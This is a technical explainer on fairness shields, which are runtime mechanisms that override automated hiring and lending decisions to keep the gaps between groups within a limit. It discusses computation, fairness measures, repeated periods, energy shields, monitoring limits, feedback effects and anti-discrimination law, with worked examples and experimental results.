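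They show that a program can still get an approximate answer by rounding the gaps, because later discounting shrinks the rounding errors too. A shield with a hard limit would have to round its remaining budget down to stay safe. In the example with a factor of 1.5, rounding down to hundredths leaves at most 300 unsettled cases and makes the limit stricter by less than 0.02 in total. The shield would then override the agent slightly more often than necessary but never break the rule.

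### Too many counters

Some rules allow merging in principle but need so many counters that it hardly helps. Ferrère and colleagues prove that a counter machine that reports the exact mode or median after every event needs roughly as many counters as there are types of event. Such a machine could need more than four billion counters to monitor the most frequent internet address. They also describe a monitor that finds the long-run mode with only four counters, by comparing two candidates at a time over longer and longer stretches. But its answer is only guaranteed to become correct eventually, so it can't be used for a rule that must hold after exactly 100 decisions.

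The hiring rule has the same problem when there are more groups, because each group adds two counters. With a horizon of 100, the number of count vectors across all lengths rises from 4.6 million for two groups to 1.7 billion for three and about 47 trillion for five. For any fixed number of groups, this number grows only polynomially with the horizon, but with five groups the polynomial has degree ten.

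If all the values in a trace are whole numbers below a fixed limit, their count, their sum and the sum of their squares determine the variance. These three numbers form a well-behaved statistic, and the number of values it can take grows only polynomially with the length of the trace. Cano and colleagues nevertheless place the variance outside their class of statistics because it is more complicated to compute.

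Solving a problem quickly may therefore depend on finding the right statistic for it. The theorem gives a sufficient condition for an efficient solution, but Cano and colleagues leave open which conditions are necessary.

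## How does a shield keep outcomes balanced between groups on every run?

The four counts that make the hiring problem quick to solve also define what a fairness shield enforces. For each person, the shield receives only their group, the system's recommendation and the cost of overriding it. Cano Córdoba explains that the system has already condensed the person's experience and education into the recommendation and the cost. The cost is therefore the shield's only indication of whether an override makes sense for that person.

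### Three measures of balance

Cano and colleagues cover three standard measures of fairness between groups, all of which a program can calculate from counts. Suppose 50 people apply for a loan, and "qualified" means that the person would repay it.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 20 | 30 |
| Accepted | 8 | 18 |
| Qualified | 8 | 20 |
| Qualified and accepted | 6 | 15 |

- **Demographic parity** compares the groups' acceptance rates. These are 8/20 = 0.4 and 18/30 = 0.6, so the gap is 0.2.
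- **Disparate impact** divides one acceptance rate by the other, which gives 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67. A value of 1 means perfect balance. The result depends on which group comes first, so a limit usually applies to the smaller rate divided by the larger. In 1978, US agencies adopted a rule of thumb that this ratio should be at least four fifths.
- **Equal opportunity** compares acceptance rates among qualified people only. These are 6/8 = 0.75 and 15/20 = 0.75, so the gap is 0.

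The same decisions break a parity limit of 0.1 but satisfy equal opportunity perfectly, and a shield can't be used to decide which measure is right. The two measures also conflict in trained models. On the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict who has a high income, Cano and colleagues trained a model to accept men and women at similar rates. Compared with ordinary training, this cut the parity gap from 16.5 percentage points to 0.2 but raised the equal-opportunity gap from 9.6 to 32.8.

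The bilingual company's rule limits the imbalance between the two language groups on the team, which is different from requiring equal acceptance rates. If 70 speakers of one language and 30 of the other apply and the company hires half of each group, demographic parity is perfect but the team is split 35 to 15. Cano Córdoba's thesis reserves the term "demographic parity" for acceptance rates, correcting Cano and colleagues' description of the team's composition as a form of it.

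### Fair on average or fair every time

Most methods for making decision systems fair work before deployment and aim for fairness on average, which doesn't guarantee fairness in any single run. Suppose a lender tosses a coin every January. If it lands heads, the lender accepts everyone from group a and no one from group b that year, and if it lands tails, the reverse. Averaged over many years, both groups have an acceptance rate of one half, but the gap between their rates is 1 in every year.

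A fairness shield guarantees that the gap between groups' outcomes is at most the bias limit κ at the end of every run. This suits an employer or bank whose record a regulator inspects once a year. However, it still allows steady favouritism. For example, with κ = 0.1, a lender that favours group b by 0.09 every year always meets the limit.

### A suitable shield always exists, but it may have to do absurd things

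Some rules are impossible to meet in a short run. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives the example of an acceptance rate that must lie between 0.6 and 0.7. After four candidates the rate can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so no shield can satisfy the rule.

Demographic parity and equal opportunity don't have this problem, because they limit only the difference between two rates. A shield that accepts everyone gives both groups a rate of 1, and one that rejects everyone gives both a rate of 0, so the gap is 0 in either case. If a group has no members to count, its rate is undefined and the gap counts as 0. So at least one correct shield exists for every limit and horizon, and the recursion can search for the one with the lowest expected cost.

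Sometimes even the shield that intervenes least must be almost as crude. Suppose the horizon is 100 decisions and the first 99 candidates all come from group a. If the last candidate comes from group b, that group's acceptance rate will be either 0 or 1. Cano and colleagues point out that if the limit on the difference between the groups' rates is below 1/100, the shield must have accepted all 99 earlier candidates or rejected them all, whatever their merits.

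More ordinary limits have a similar effect. With κ = 0.1, if group b's only candidate comes last, the acceptance rate for group a after 99 candidates must be at most 0.1 or at least 0.9, which means at most nine acceptances or at most nine rejections. Suppose the system recommends accepting every second candidate, and the first 19 candidates, all from group a, have led to ten acceptances and nine rejections. The shield must now accept everyone until someone from group b appears, because a tenth rejection would make the limit impossible to meet if group b's only candidate came last.

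Cano and colleagues consider such lopsided sequences rare in most applications, but how rare they are depends on the size of the smaller group. The chance that none of the first 19 candidates come from group b is about two in a million if half of all candidates belong to that group, but 13.5% if only a tenth do.

### What a wrong forecast costs

Wrong probabilities for future candidates increase a fairness shield's cost but don't break its guarantee. In the earlier example with two candidates, the system recommended acceptance with probability 0.8 for group a and 0.4 for group b. When the first candidate was a borderline one from group b, the shield overrode the recommended rejection because doing so had an expected total cost of 0.3, compared with 0.4 for waiting.

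Now suppose the designer wrongly assumes that the system recommends acceptance half the time for both groups. The shield then calculates a cost of 0.45 for overriding and 0.25 for waiting, so it waits. Waiting actually costs 0.4, 0.1 more than necessary. But if the second candidate is from group a, the shield still makes the two decisions match.

The guarantee is at risk only if the designer rules out a case that can occur. For example, if the designer assumed that no one from group b would ever apply, the shield would not override any decisions, and the first applicant from group b could break the limit.

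Cano and colleagues relied on this robustness in their experiments. They took the size of each group from the data but assumed that every person was as likely to be recommended for acceptance as for rejection.

### The experiments

The experiments used four datasets common in fairness research: Adult, COMPAS (which concerns reoffending), German Credit and Bank Marketing. The groups differed by race, gender or age, which gave seven combinations of dataset and attribute. Neural networks were trained on each combination with five methods. One method only minimised errors, and the other four also discouraged unfairness. For example, one penalised differences in acceptance rates between groups, and another penalised the network if an adversary could guess a person's group from its internal representation.

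The horizon was 100 decisions for demographic parity and 75 for equal opportunity, with bias limits of 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 and 30 simulated runs. The models never broke the limit with a shield, but without one they broke it in 44% of cases for demographic parity (an appendix table gives 42.46%) and 65% for equal opportunity.

With a shield, the gap between groups usually ended well within the limit. For parity, the median gap was 83% of the limit without a shield and 42% with one. For equal opportunity, it fell from 176% to 21%.

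Computing a shield for equal opportunity took 1.5 seconds and 1.3 GB of memory, compared with about one second and 30 MB for parity. It needs more memory because the program must also track unqualified people and the latest decision, whose true label is still unknown. Even without that latest decision, equal opportunity has 24 million possible sets of counts for up to 75 decisions, while parity has 4.6 million for up to 100 decisions.

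The overrides also made the decisions less accurate. The table shows the loss of accuracy for the models trained only to minimise errors, with a limit of 0.1. For comparison, the last column gives the calculated loss, as a percentage of the model's original accuracy, if a shield had rejected everyone.

| Dataset and attribute | Share of smaller group | Loss, parity | Loss, equal opportunity | Loss from rejecting everyone |
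|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 33% | 1.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| Adult, race | 10% | 1.2% | 11.6% | 11.9% |
| Bank, age | 3% | 8.7% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| COMPAS, gender | 19% | 1.8% | 18.4% | 16.6% |
| COMPAS, race | 34% | 1.0% | 18.9% | 15.9% |
| German, age | 19% | 3.5% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| German, gender | 31% | 0.5% | 54.4% | 60.3% |

For parity, the losses were small on every dataset except Bank Marketing, where they ranged from 6.5% to 8.7% across the five training methods. The smaller age group there has only two or three members in a run of 100. If the model accepts one of them early, that group's acceptance rate is high, and the shield may have to accept many unsuitable people from the larger group to match it. Rejecting everyone would have been fairer and more accurate, but the shield was designed to minimise overrides, under the assumption that half of all recommendations would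 be acceptances.

### Why equal opportunity was so expensive

In every row, the losses for equal opportunity are close to those from rejecting everyone. This suggests that the shields met the limit by rejecting almost everyone.

The shields had so little freedom because they had to guarantee balance on every run. Under demographic parity, every new person changes one of the rates or at least the count behind it, so later decisions can repair an early gap, but under equal opportunity, an unqualified person changes neither. If the gap is above the limit after 20 decisions and the remaining 55 people all turn out to be unqualified, it will still be above the limit at the end. A shield that has to succeed on every run must therefore keep the gap within the limit after every decision.

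This leaves the shield almost no choice at the start. The first qualified person from each group must receive the same decision, since otherwise the gap would be 1. Suppose the shield rejected both, so both rates are 0. If it now accepts someone who turns out to be qualified, that group's rate rises to 1/n, where n is the number of qualified people from the group so far. With a limit of 0.1, n must be at least 10, so the shield has to reject everyone until then. If it accepted the first two instead, it has to accept everyone until n reaches 10, for the same reason.

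Many runs of 75 decisions are too short to get past this stage. On Bank Marketing, the smaller age group has about two members in such a run, qualified or not. A looser limit helps because the shield gets past this stage sooner. On German Credit, raising the limit from 0.1 to 0.2 reduced losses from 52–60% to 25–38% across the five training methods.

The shields' perfect record for equal opportunity is therefore a weak reason to use them. A lender can satisfy this measure by rejecting nearly every qualified applicant in both groups, which helps neither group. A designer who needs the measure could use a longer horizon, accept a small probability of failure, or start counting only after each group has enough qualified members.

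### Is the shield correcting bias or luck?

Even a fair system can exceed a limit on the gap between two groups' acceptance rates by chance. Suppose 50 people from each group apply, and the system accepts each person with probability 0.5. The difference between the two numbers of acceptances then has the same distribution as the number of heads in 100 fair coin tosses, minus 50. The gap exceeds 0.1 when the numbers differ by at least six, which happens in 27% of runs. It exceeds a limit of 0.05 in 62% of runs and a limit of 0.2 in 3.5%.

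Unequal group sizes make this worse. If one group has ten members and the other has 90, and every member has a 0.25 chance of being accepted, the gap between the groups' acceptance rates exceeds 0.1 in about half of all runs. The smaller racial group in the Adult dataset is also roughly a tenth of the total. The 44% rate at which unshielded models broke the parity limit is therefore a poor measure of how biased they were.

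When a shield corrects a chance imbalance, it changes the decision about someone even though the system treated both groups alike. Whether that is acceptable depends on the rule's purpose. *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes fair outcomes from fair probabilities of those outcomes. A company that needs speakers of both languages cares about outcomes, because a shortage of speakers of one language is just as inconvenient when it happens by chance. If the rule is meant to stop discrimination, overriding a chance imbalance harms one person without remedying any discrimination.

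The shield can't correct only the gaps caused by bias, because short runs don't contain enough information to distinguish bias from chance. With 50 decisions for a group, the 95% confidence interval in *Algorithmic Fairness* extends 0.19 on either side of the observed acceptance rate, which is far too wide to detect a true gap of 0.1 between groups.

*Algorithmic Fairness* also describes a more tolerant shield for a single acceptance rate. It intervenes only when the probability that the run would end within the limit without intervention falls below a chosen level, such as 95%. But the rule works badly if the probability starts below that level, as in the example with two groups of 50, where it is 73%. The shield then reverses every decision, including those that would have helped, until the probability is high enough.

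A longer horizon is a better remedy. With 500 people in each group instead of 50, a fair system exceeds a gap of 0.1 in about 0.14% of runs, so nearly all the violations that a shield prevents come from real differences in treatment. Before deploying a shield, a designer can calculate how often a fair system would break the proposed limit, and choose a different limit or horizon if that rate is too high.

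### The same candidate at a different moment

A fairness shield may treat two equally good candidates differently because of when they apply. In the two-candidate example, suppose the second candidate is from group b and the system recommends rejection. The shield accepts this candidate if the first was from group a and was accepted, but it rejects the same application if the first candidate was rejected.

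Any useful shield that guarantees balance on every run conflicts with individual fairness, the idea that similar people should receive similar decisions. Suppose a shield ignores the past and accepts some kinds of candidates but rejects others. In some run, everyone from one group will be of an accepted kind and everyone from the other will be of a rejected kind, so the gap is 1. If the decision depends only on the group, this happens whenever both groups appear. A shield that ignores the past can therefore meet the limit only by accepting everyone or rejecting everyone.

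Setting a lower cost for overriding decisions in borderline cases can at least direct more of the shield's overrides to those cases. Cano and colleagues did not test this. Their experiments used equal costs, so the shield made no distinction between rejecting an outstanding candidate and rejecting a doubtful one.

The 2026 energy shields of Cano and colleagues address a related complaint, that existing fairness shields switch abruptly between doing nothing and taking full control. An energy shield overrides decisions at random, with a probability that grows with the imbalance. In one of their settings, two companies should each win about half of all advertising slots. If one company has won 55% of the slots so far, the shield overrides a decision in that company's favour with probability 27%. At 60%, the probability rises to 72%. Two similar cases that arrive a few steps apart therefore have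 similar chances of being overridden, although the shield may still override one and not the other. However, the limit on imbalance in a finite run holds only with high probability, not on every run.

If an employer can wait until all applications are in, it can compare all the candidates and choose the overrides that do the least harm, instead of deciding in order of arrival.

### Using group membership in the decision

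A fairness shield needs each person's group as an input when it makes a decision, and it sometimes changes the decision because of that group. Many anti-discrimination laws restrict this, even when the purpose is to help a disadvantaged group.

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to alter the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If an automated screening score counts as such a test, a shield that overrides it by race or sex would appear to violate this ban. The Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* also suggests that such a shield could be unlawful. The city of New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than minority candidates. The court ruled that the city had violated Title VII because it lacked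 strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Kalanke* (1995) that an employer may not automatically give priority to equally qualified women where women are under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it allowed such a priority if every male candidate receives an individual assessment that can overturn it. A shield that decides from counts and costs provides no such assessment, and the people whose outcomes it changes need not be equally qualified.

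The law may be more permissive for other attributes and purposes. For example, a company that serves customers in two languages has an ordinary business reason to count how many employees speak each. Cano and colleagues also suggest that a shield could correct a system's recommendations before a human expert makes the final decision. The expert could then assess each person individually, but the person's group would still influence the recommendation. The shield also could no longer guarantee balanced outcomes, because the expert might not follow its advice.

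### Labels that nobody observes

To enforce equal opportunity, the shield also needs feedback after each decision on whether the person was truly qualified. In the experiments, the datasets supplied this label for everyone. In practice, a bank learns whether a borrower repays, but it never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that the classical setting in machine learning assumes the correct label becomes known whatever the decision.

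If the shield counted only the labels that the bank observes, every applicant known to be qualified would be one the bank had accepted. The acceptance rate among known qualified applicants would then be 1 in both groups, so the gap would always be 0. The shield would never intervene, even if the bank rejected all but one of the qualified applicants from group a.

A bank could estimate the missing labels with a statistical model, but the shield would then guarantee a balance between estimates, which may be biased. The bank could also grant loans to a random sample of the people it would otherwise reject and use their repayments to estimate how many qualified people it turns away. This gives unbiased data but costs money, and it doesn't supply a label for each rejected person.

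Delayed labels are another obstacle. The shields in the experiments received each label almost immediately, but a loan may take years to repay. Cano Córdoba makes the same point about hiring, where an employer can judge candidates only after they have worked with the team for some time. Demographic parity avoids all these difficulties because it needs no labels, but it also does not depend on who is qualified.

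## Does fairness last when one period follows another?

A regulator may check a company's record every year and also look at all the years together. Equal acceptance rates for two groups in each year do not guarantee equal rates overall. Suppose ten people apply in each of two years. In the first year, one is from group a and nine are from group b, and the company rejects them all. In the second year, nine are from a and one is from b, and the company accepts them all. The gap between the groups' acceptance rates is 0 in both years. But over the two years, the company has accepted nine of the ten people from a and one of the ten from b, so the gap is 0.8.

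Cano and colleagues' paper on fairness shields gives this example for periods of any length T, with a combined gap of 1 − 2/T. The paper misprints the second period's counts as T people from each group; they should be T − 1 from a and 1 from b.

The same thing can happen when the company accepts some people and rejects others in every period. Suppose 100 people apply per period and the bias limit κ is 0.1.

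| | Accepted from a | Accepted from b | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 90 | 0.089 |
| Period 2 | 89 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 0.089 |
| Both together | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.8 |

A group's overall acceptance rate is the average of its rates in the two periods, weighted by how many of its members applied in each. Most people from group a applied when the company was accepting nearly everyone, and most people from group b applied when it was rejecting nearly everyone. The groups' overall rates can therefore differ widely even when their rates within each period are close. Statisticians call this kind of effect Simpson's paradox.

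### Three shields for repeated periods

Suppose the gap over all decisions so far must be at most κ at the end of every period. An ideal shield would meet this requirement while minimizing its highest expected cost in any period, but Cano and colleagues leave open whether such a shield exists. They propose three practical alternatives, which work for demographic parity and equal opportunity but not for disparate impact, because their proofs require the fairness measure to be a difference between two rates.

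The simplest approach is to compute a shield for one period and reuse it, resetting all counts to zero at the start of each period. This keeps the gap within the limit in every period. It also keeps the gap over all periods combined within the limit if both groups are equally large in every period. For example, with 25 people from each group and κ = 0.2, the numbers of acceptances can differ by at most 5 per period. After ten periods they differ by at most 50 out of 250, which is again 0.2.

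The total also stays within the limit if the groups differ in size but always appear in the same ratio, such as 80 to 20, because each period then has the same weight for both groups. But even a small change in the ratio can push the total over the limit. Suppose the company accepts 3 of 5 people from group a and 2 of 4 from group b in one period, then 2 of 4 from a and 2 of 5 from b in the next. The gap in acceptance rates is 0.1 in each period, but the total rates are 5 of 9 and 4 of 9, a gap of about 0.11.

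The second alternative is to keep each group's acceptance rate within a fixed range, such as 0.3 to 0.4, in every period. A group's overall rate lies between its lowest and highest per-period rates, so it stays in the range too. If both groups' rates are in the same range of width κ, the gap between them can't exceed κ.

A shield cannot guarantee a fixed range for very small groups, because their acceptance rates can take only a few values. Cano and colleagues prove that a shield can keep a group's rate between l and u if the group has at least 1/(u − l) members in the period, or ten for a range of width 0.1. The shield can then accept l × n, rounded up, of the group's first n members. Rounding adds less than one person, and in a group of at least ten, a range of width 0.1 has room for one extra acceptance. If either group has too few members in a period, the shield does not have to keep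 the rates within the range for that period.

That exemption can apply often. If a fifth of all applicants belong to the smaller group, a period of 50 people has a 56% chance of including at least ten of them. The chance that this happens in ten periods in a row is about 0.3%.

The third alternative is to recompute the shield at the start of each period. The recursion is the same as for a single period, except that the final check adds the counts from all earlier periods to the new ones. The check therefore applies to the fairness gap over the whole record, which is the gap the rule limits.

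Sometimes the record from earlier periods makes it impossible for any shield to guarantee fairness in the next. Suppose the acceptance rates for groups a and b may differ by at most 0.05, and the company has so far accepted 1 of 2 people from a and 49 of 98 from b. In the next period, the first 99 people are all from b. If the last person is also from b, the rate for b must end within 0.05 of 1/2. If the last person is from a, the rate for a becomes 1/3 or 2/3, and the rate for b must be within 0.05 of that. The shield must decide on the first 99 people before it knows which group the last one is from, and no rate for b works in both cases. Cano and colleagues use a limit of 0.1 in this example, but a shield can meet that limit by keeping b's rate near 0.42.

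They prove that a suitable shield exists if

1/n_a + 1/n_b ≤ κ + (the gap so far),

where n_a and n_b are the groups' total sizes at the end of the new period. The inequality has to hold whoever applies. The proof has the shield continue at each group's old rate, rounding down for the group that is ahead and up for the one that is behind. The gap then can't grow, but rounding may reverse it, and the inequality keeps the reversed gap within the limit. With κ = 0.1 and no gap after the first 50 people, 12 members in the smaller group are enough. If the condition fails, the shield does nothing in that period.

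### Results over ten periods

Cano and colleagues tested the three shields on the same datasets as before, with ten periods of 50 people and 20 runs each. They used only the models trained to minimise errors. In the table, "condition held" refers to the condition in each shield's proof. The accuracy losses are averages over the seven combinations of dataset and attribute at a limit of 0.1.

| Measure and shield | Condition held | Runs fair | Accuracy loss |
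|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, reused | 0% | 95.71% | 4.8% |
| Parity, fixed range | 43.8% | 83.1% | 8.6% |
| Parity, recomputed | 100% | 100% | 1.1% |
| Equal opportunity, reused | 0% | 100% | 27.5% |
| Equal opportunity, fixed range | 4.1% | 56.4% | 8.0% |
| Equal opportunity, recomputed | 49.8% | 100% | 8.0% |

For parity, the recomputed shield was the fairest and most accurate. The reused shield did well even though its condition never held, because most runs don't have changes as extreme as those in the example with ten people. The fixed range lost considerable accuracy because it limits each group's acceptance rate even when the groups' rates are equal.

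The table's 100% for the recomputed shield's condition under parity is hard to reconcile with the inequality. On Bank Marketing, the smaller age group has only one or two members in a typical first period, too few to satisfy the inequality at any of the limits tested. The experiment may instead have counted how often a correct shield existed, since one can exist even when the inequality fails.

As in a single period, the reused shield probably achieved its perfect record on equal opportunity by rejecting almost everyone. On German Credit, it reduced the model's accuracy by about 62%, slightly more than rejecting everyone would have. If both groups have rates near 0 in each period, combining the periods doesn't create a gap. The fixed-range shield's smaller loss of accuracy is no great success either, since that shield was usually inactive.

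Computing a shield took less than two seconds, as in the single-period experiments. This happens only once for the reused and fixed-range shields but every period for the recomputed shield. Cano and colleagues recommend the first two for fast applications such as online advertising and the recomputed shield for banking, where a few seconds don't matter.

The recomputed shield's accuracy loss fell in later periods because each new decision changes the total acceptance rates less as the record grows. For the same reason, the rule restricts each new period less. Suppose 25 people from each group apply per period, and both groups have the same acceptance rate after nine periods. In the tenth period, the company could accept everyone from group a and no one from group b, and the total gap would be only 25/250 = 0.1. A regulator who cares about each period as well as the total needs a shield that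 checks both.

### Overriding with a growing probability

Cano and colleagues' energy shields have no periods. In the advertising example, a decision-maker gives each slot to company A with probability p and otherwise to company B. The shield keeps track of x, A's share of the slots so far. It overrides decisions with a probability ζ(x), the energy function, which is 0 at a chosen share called the pivot and rises on either side. The function must be smooth and flat at the pivot, so the shield hardly intervenes near it. One example is

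ζ(x) = 1 − exp(−128 × (x − 0.5)²),

with its pivot at 0.5, which produces the 27% and 72% of the earlier example. The shield only overrides decisions that would move the share away from the pivot. Above the pivot it may take slots from A, and below it, from B.

Cano and colleagues distinguish two goals. Running fairness, a safety property, requires the share to stay within a tolerated range, such as 0.4 to 0.6, at every step after an initial period. Limit fairness, a liveness property, requires the share to converge to a value in a narrower range, such as 0.49 to 0.51.

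The share does not usually converge to the pivot. Above the pivot, A wins the next slot with probability p × (1 − ζ(x)), and the share stops drifting when this probability equals x. If p is 0.65, the share settles at about 0.54 under the function above, because the shield's chance of intervening falls to zero as the share approaches 0.5. For the share to settle at 0.5, the shield must still take 23% of A's slots at that point, since 0.65 × (1 − 0.23) ≈ 0.5. Moving the pivot to 0.4 and replacing 128 with 26 achieves this.

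Cano and colleagues prove that the share converges with probability 1 to the value where the two influences balance. In the long run, the shield overrides a fraction of decisions equal to the distance between p and that value, which here is 0.65 − 0.5 = 0.15, or 15%. No shield could reach the same share with fewer overrides.

The guarantee for running fairness is weaker. If the share settles at 0.5 and the tolerated range is 0.4 to 0.6, the theorem bounds the probability of being outside the range at step t by

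2 × exp(−t / 3,200).

This bound is above 1 for the first 2,200 decisions, so it is useless there. It is also very conservative. Even without a shield, a fair decision-maker's share is within this range after 100 decisions about 96% of the time. Cano and colleagues therefore calculate the exact probabilities for the early steps with a recursion over counts and use the bound only for the remaining steps. They also prove that a steeper function never increases the probability of leaving the range, so a program can search for the least steep function that keeps this probability low enough.

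The method extends to two groups with separate acceptance rates. Suppose a system accepts 70% of people from group a and 40% from group b, and the gap between these rates should converge to 0. When the gap is 0, the shield must override 23% of acceptances in a and 23% of rejections in b, which brings both rates to 54%.

In a simulation with p = 0.3, Cano and colleagues compared an energy shield with the periodic shields and with a naive shield that intervenes only when the next decision would break the limit. With the wide range, the periodic shields left the share near the edge of that range, and it never approached 0.5. With the narrow range, the periodic shields brought the share to 0.5 but intervened much more often, and the naive shield overrode almost as many decisions as possible. The energy shield moved the share towards 0.5 with an intermediate number of overrides.

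They also ran the shields on 500 people at a time from Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. These are averages over 18 combinations of dataset, attribute and training method:

| Shield | Parity gap after a third of the run | Parity gap at the end | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.043 | 0.026 | 24.7 |
| Reused | 0.045 | 0.036 | 23.5 |
| Recomputed | 0.072 | 0.072 | 5.9 |

The comparison is slightly uneven because the older shields only had to keep the gap within 0.15, while the energy shield was also meant to bring the long-run gap to at most 0.075. The recomputed shield met the 0.15 limit with a quarter of the overrides, so it is the better choice if only that limit matters. In one combination, German Credit by gender with ordinary training, the energy shield hardly intervened and ended with a gap of 0.095. This is consistent with the theorem, which sets no deadline for bringing the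 gap within 0.075.

### What can be monitored or enforced without full knowledge?

*Algorithmic Fairness* sets out which guarantees are possible under which assumptions. It models each decision as a coin toss whose probability of acceptance may change over time. A monitor only watches the decisions and estimates how fair they are, while a shield also changes them. The quantity of interest can be the share of acceptances, the average probability behind the decisions or the current probability.

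| What is known | What a monitor can estimate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The share of acceptances so far, exactly |
| The probability never changes | All three quantities, now and in future |
| The system switches at random between a few probabilities, and the monitor sees each switch | All three quantities, a fixed number of steps ahead |
| The same, but the switches are hidden | Long-run values, if the system is known to mix its probabilities fast enough |
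| Each outcome changes the probability by a known amount | The current probability and the average so far |

Without any assumptions, no monitor can estimate the long-run share. A system that has rejected everyone so far may keep rejecting everyone forever, or it may start accepting everyone tomorrow. The record so far is the same in both cases, but the long-run share is 0 in the first and 1 in the second.

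A monitor can also give misleading results if its assumptions are wrong. Suppose a system alternates between long periods of equal length, accepting people with probability 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the next. A monitor that assumes a fixed probability would report a strong bias with high confidence, although the system accepts half of all people in the long run.

The margin of error also depends on how reliable the monitor's estimate must be. With a fixed probability and 95% confidence, the margin after 1,000 decisions is 0.043 if the estimate only has to be right at that moment, and 0.094 if it has to be right at every step of an endless run.

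A shield can guarantee fairness with little knowledge. *Algorithmic Fairness* describes one that accepts everyone while the share accepted is at or below a target and rejects everyone while it is above. This works for any decision-maker, as long as the permitted range after t decisions always extends at least 1/t on either side of the target. The ranges need some restriction because the t-th decision can move the share by at most 1/t, so no shield can follow a range that suddenly jumps from around 0.2 to around 0.8.

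Such a shield ignores the system's recommendations. Keeping overrides low requires knowledge of future decisions, and the lowest-cost shields in the 2025 framework assume a known, fixed probability p. The energy shields relax this assumption. If p is fixed but unknown, they can estimate it from the original decisions and still reach their long-run target. If p keeps changing in unknown ways, they can no longer make the share converge to a chosen value, but a steep function still keeps it within a range. With the function above and its pivot at 0.5, the long-run share stays between about 0.43 and 0.57, however p changes.

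### When decisions change who applies

All the fairness shields use a fixed distribution θ for the next person's group, recommendation and override cost. But a company's decisions can change who applies later and how well they do.

Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023), give the example of a bank that tries to be fair by lending to eligible people from two groups, a and b, with equal probability. If group b has lower credit scores and a higher risk of default, the loans can leave it worse off. Suppose each group has 100 members, the same number from each apply, and the bank lends to 20 from each. A repayment raises a person's score by one point, and a default lowers it by one. If 18 borrowers from a and 8 from b repay, the average score rises by 0.16 in a and falls by 0.04 in b. A parity shield would not intervene, because the acceptance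 rates are equal, even though the gap in average scores has widened.

The monitor directly estimates the difference in average scores from the scores, decisions and repayments it observes. It doesn't require the bank's policy, but it must be given the rule for how each outcome changes a score. It can warn the bank that the difference is growing, but it doesn't change any decisions.

Refusing loans can also do damage, because people who never borrow can't build a credit history, as *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) points out. According to *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), a central finding of the field is that fairness in each round may not produce fairness over the whole period, and may even harm the disadvantaged group. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) reports that Liu and colleagues showed in 2018 that repeatedly enforcing demographic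 parity or equal opportunity can do worse than maximising the decision-maker's gain. It studies policies that prioritise improving people's scores, and proves that they sacrifice little of that gain.

Feedback affects a fairness shield that covers a single period in the same way as any other wrong forecast. It can raise the cost, but the shield still enforces the limit. However, the limit can become meaningless if people from b stop applying because the company has rejected so many of them. Later periods then contain only people from a, and the gap in those periods counts as 0.

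Cano and colleagues suggest including feedback by letting θ depend on the trace, so that θ(x | τ) replaces θ(x) in the recursion.

The earlier example with two candidates shows how this changes the shield's decisions. The first candidate is from b, and the system recommends rejection. With a fixed distribution, the shield overrides the recommendation if overriding costs less than 0.3. Now suppose that the second candidate is from b with probability 0.8 if the company accepts the first and 0.2 if it rejects the first. The expected later costs are 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 after a rejection and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 after an acceptance, so the shield should override if overriding costs less than the difference, 0.6. A shield designed for a fixed distribution would follow too many of these rejections.

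The computation can remain manageable. If people react only to how many in their group were accepted and rejected, the four existing counters are enough. If they react to repayments, the program also needs counters for those. *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that the method is efficient for any feedback that a counter automaton can describe, but reports no known work on enforcement in this setting as of 2025.

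The designer must also know how people react to decisions. *FairSense* (2025) represents this with a function that takes the current state of the population and a decision, and returns the probabilities of the next state. This function is much harder to estimate than the current mix of applicants, because it must predict the effects of decisions the company has never made.

Even with a perfect model of the feedback, the recursion could optimise for the wrong thing. It minimises the cost of overrides, and none are needed when all the candidates come from one group. Suppose the first candidate is from a, the system recommends rejection, and accepting the candidate would ensure that the second is also from a. The later cost would then be 0 after accepting, compared with 0.2 after rejecting if half of the next candidates would be from b. If the override costs 0.1, the shield would accept the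 first candidate because doing so prevents the next one from being from b.

A designer could instead limit the difference in average credit scores between groups. But a shield can't control who repays a loan. To guarantee this limit on every run, it would have to account for the possibility that every borrower in one group defaults, so it could permit very few loans. A more useful rule would tolerate a small probability of failure, but its guarantee would depend on accurate probabilities for how people respond.
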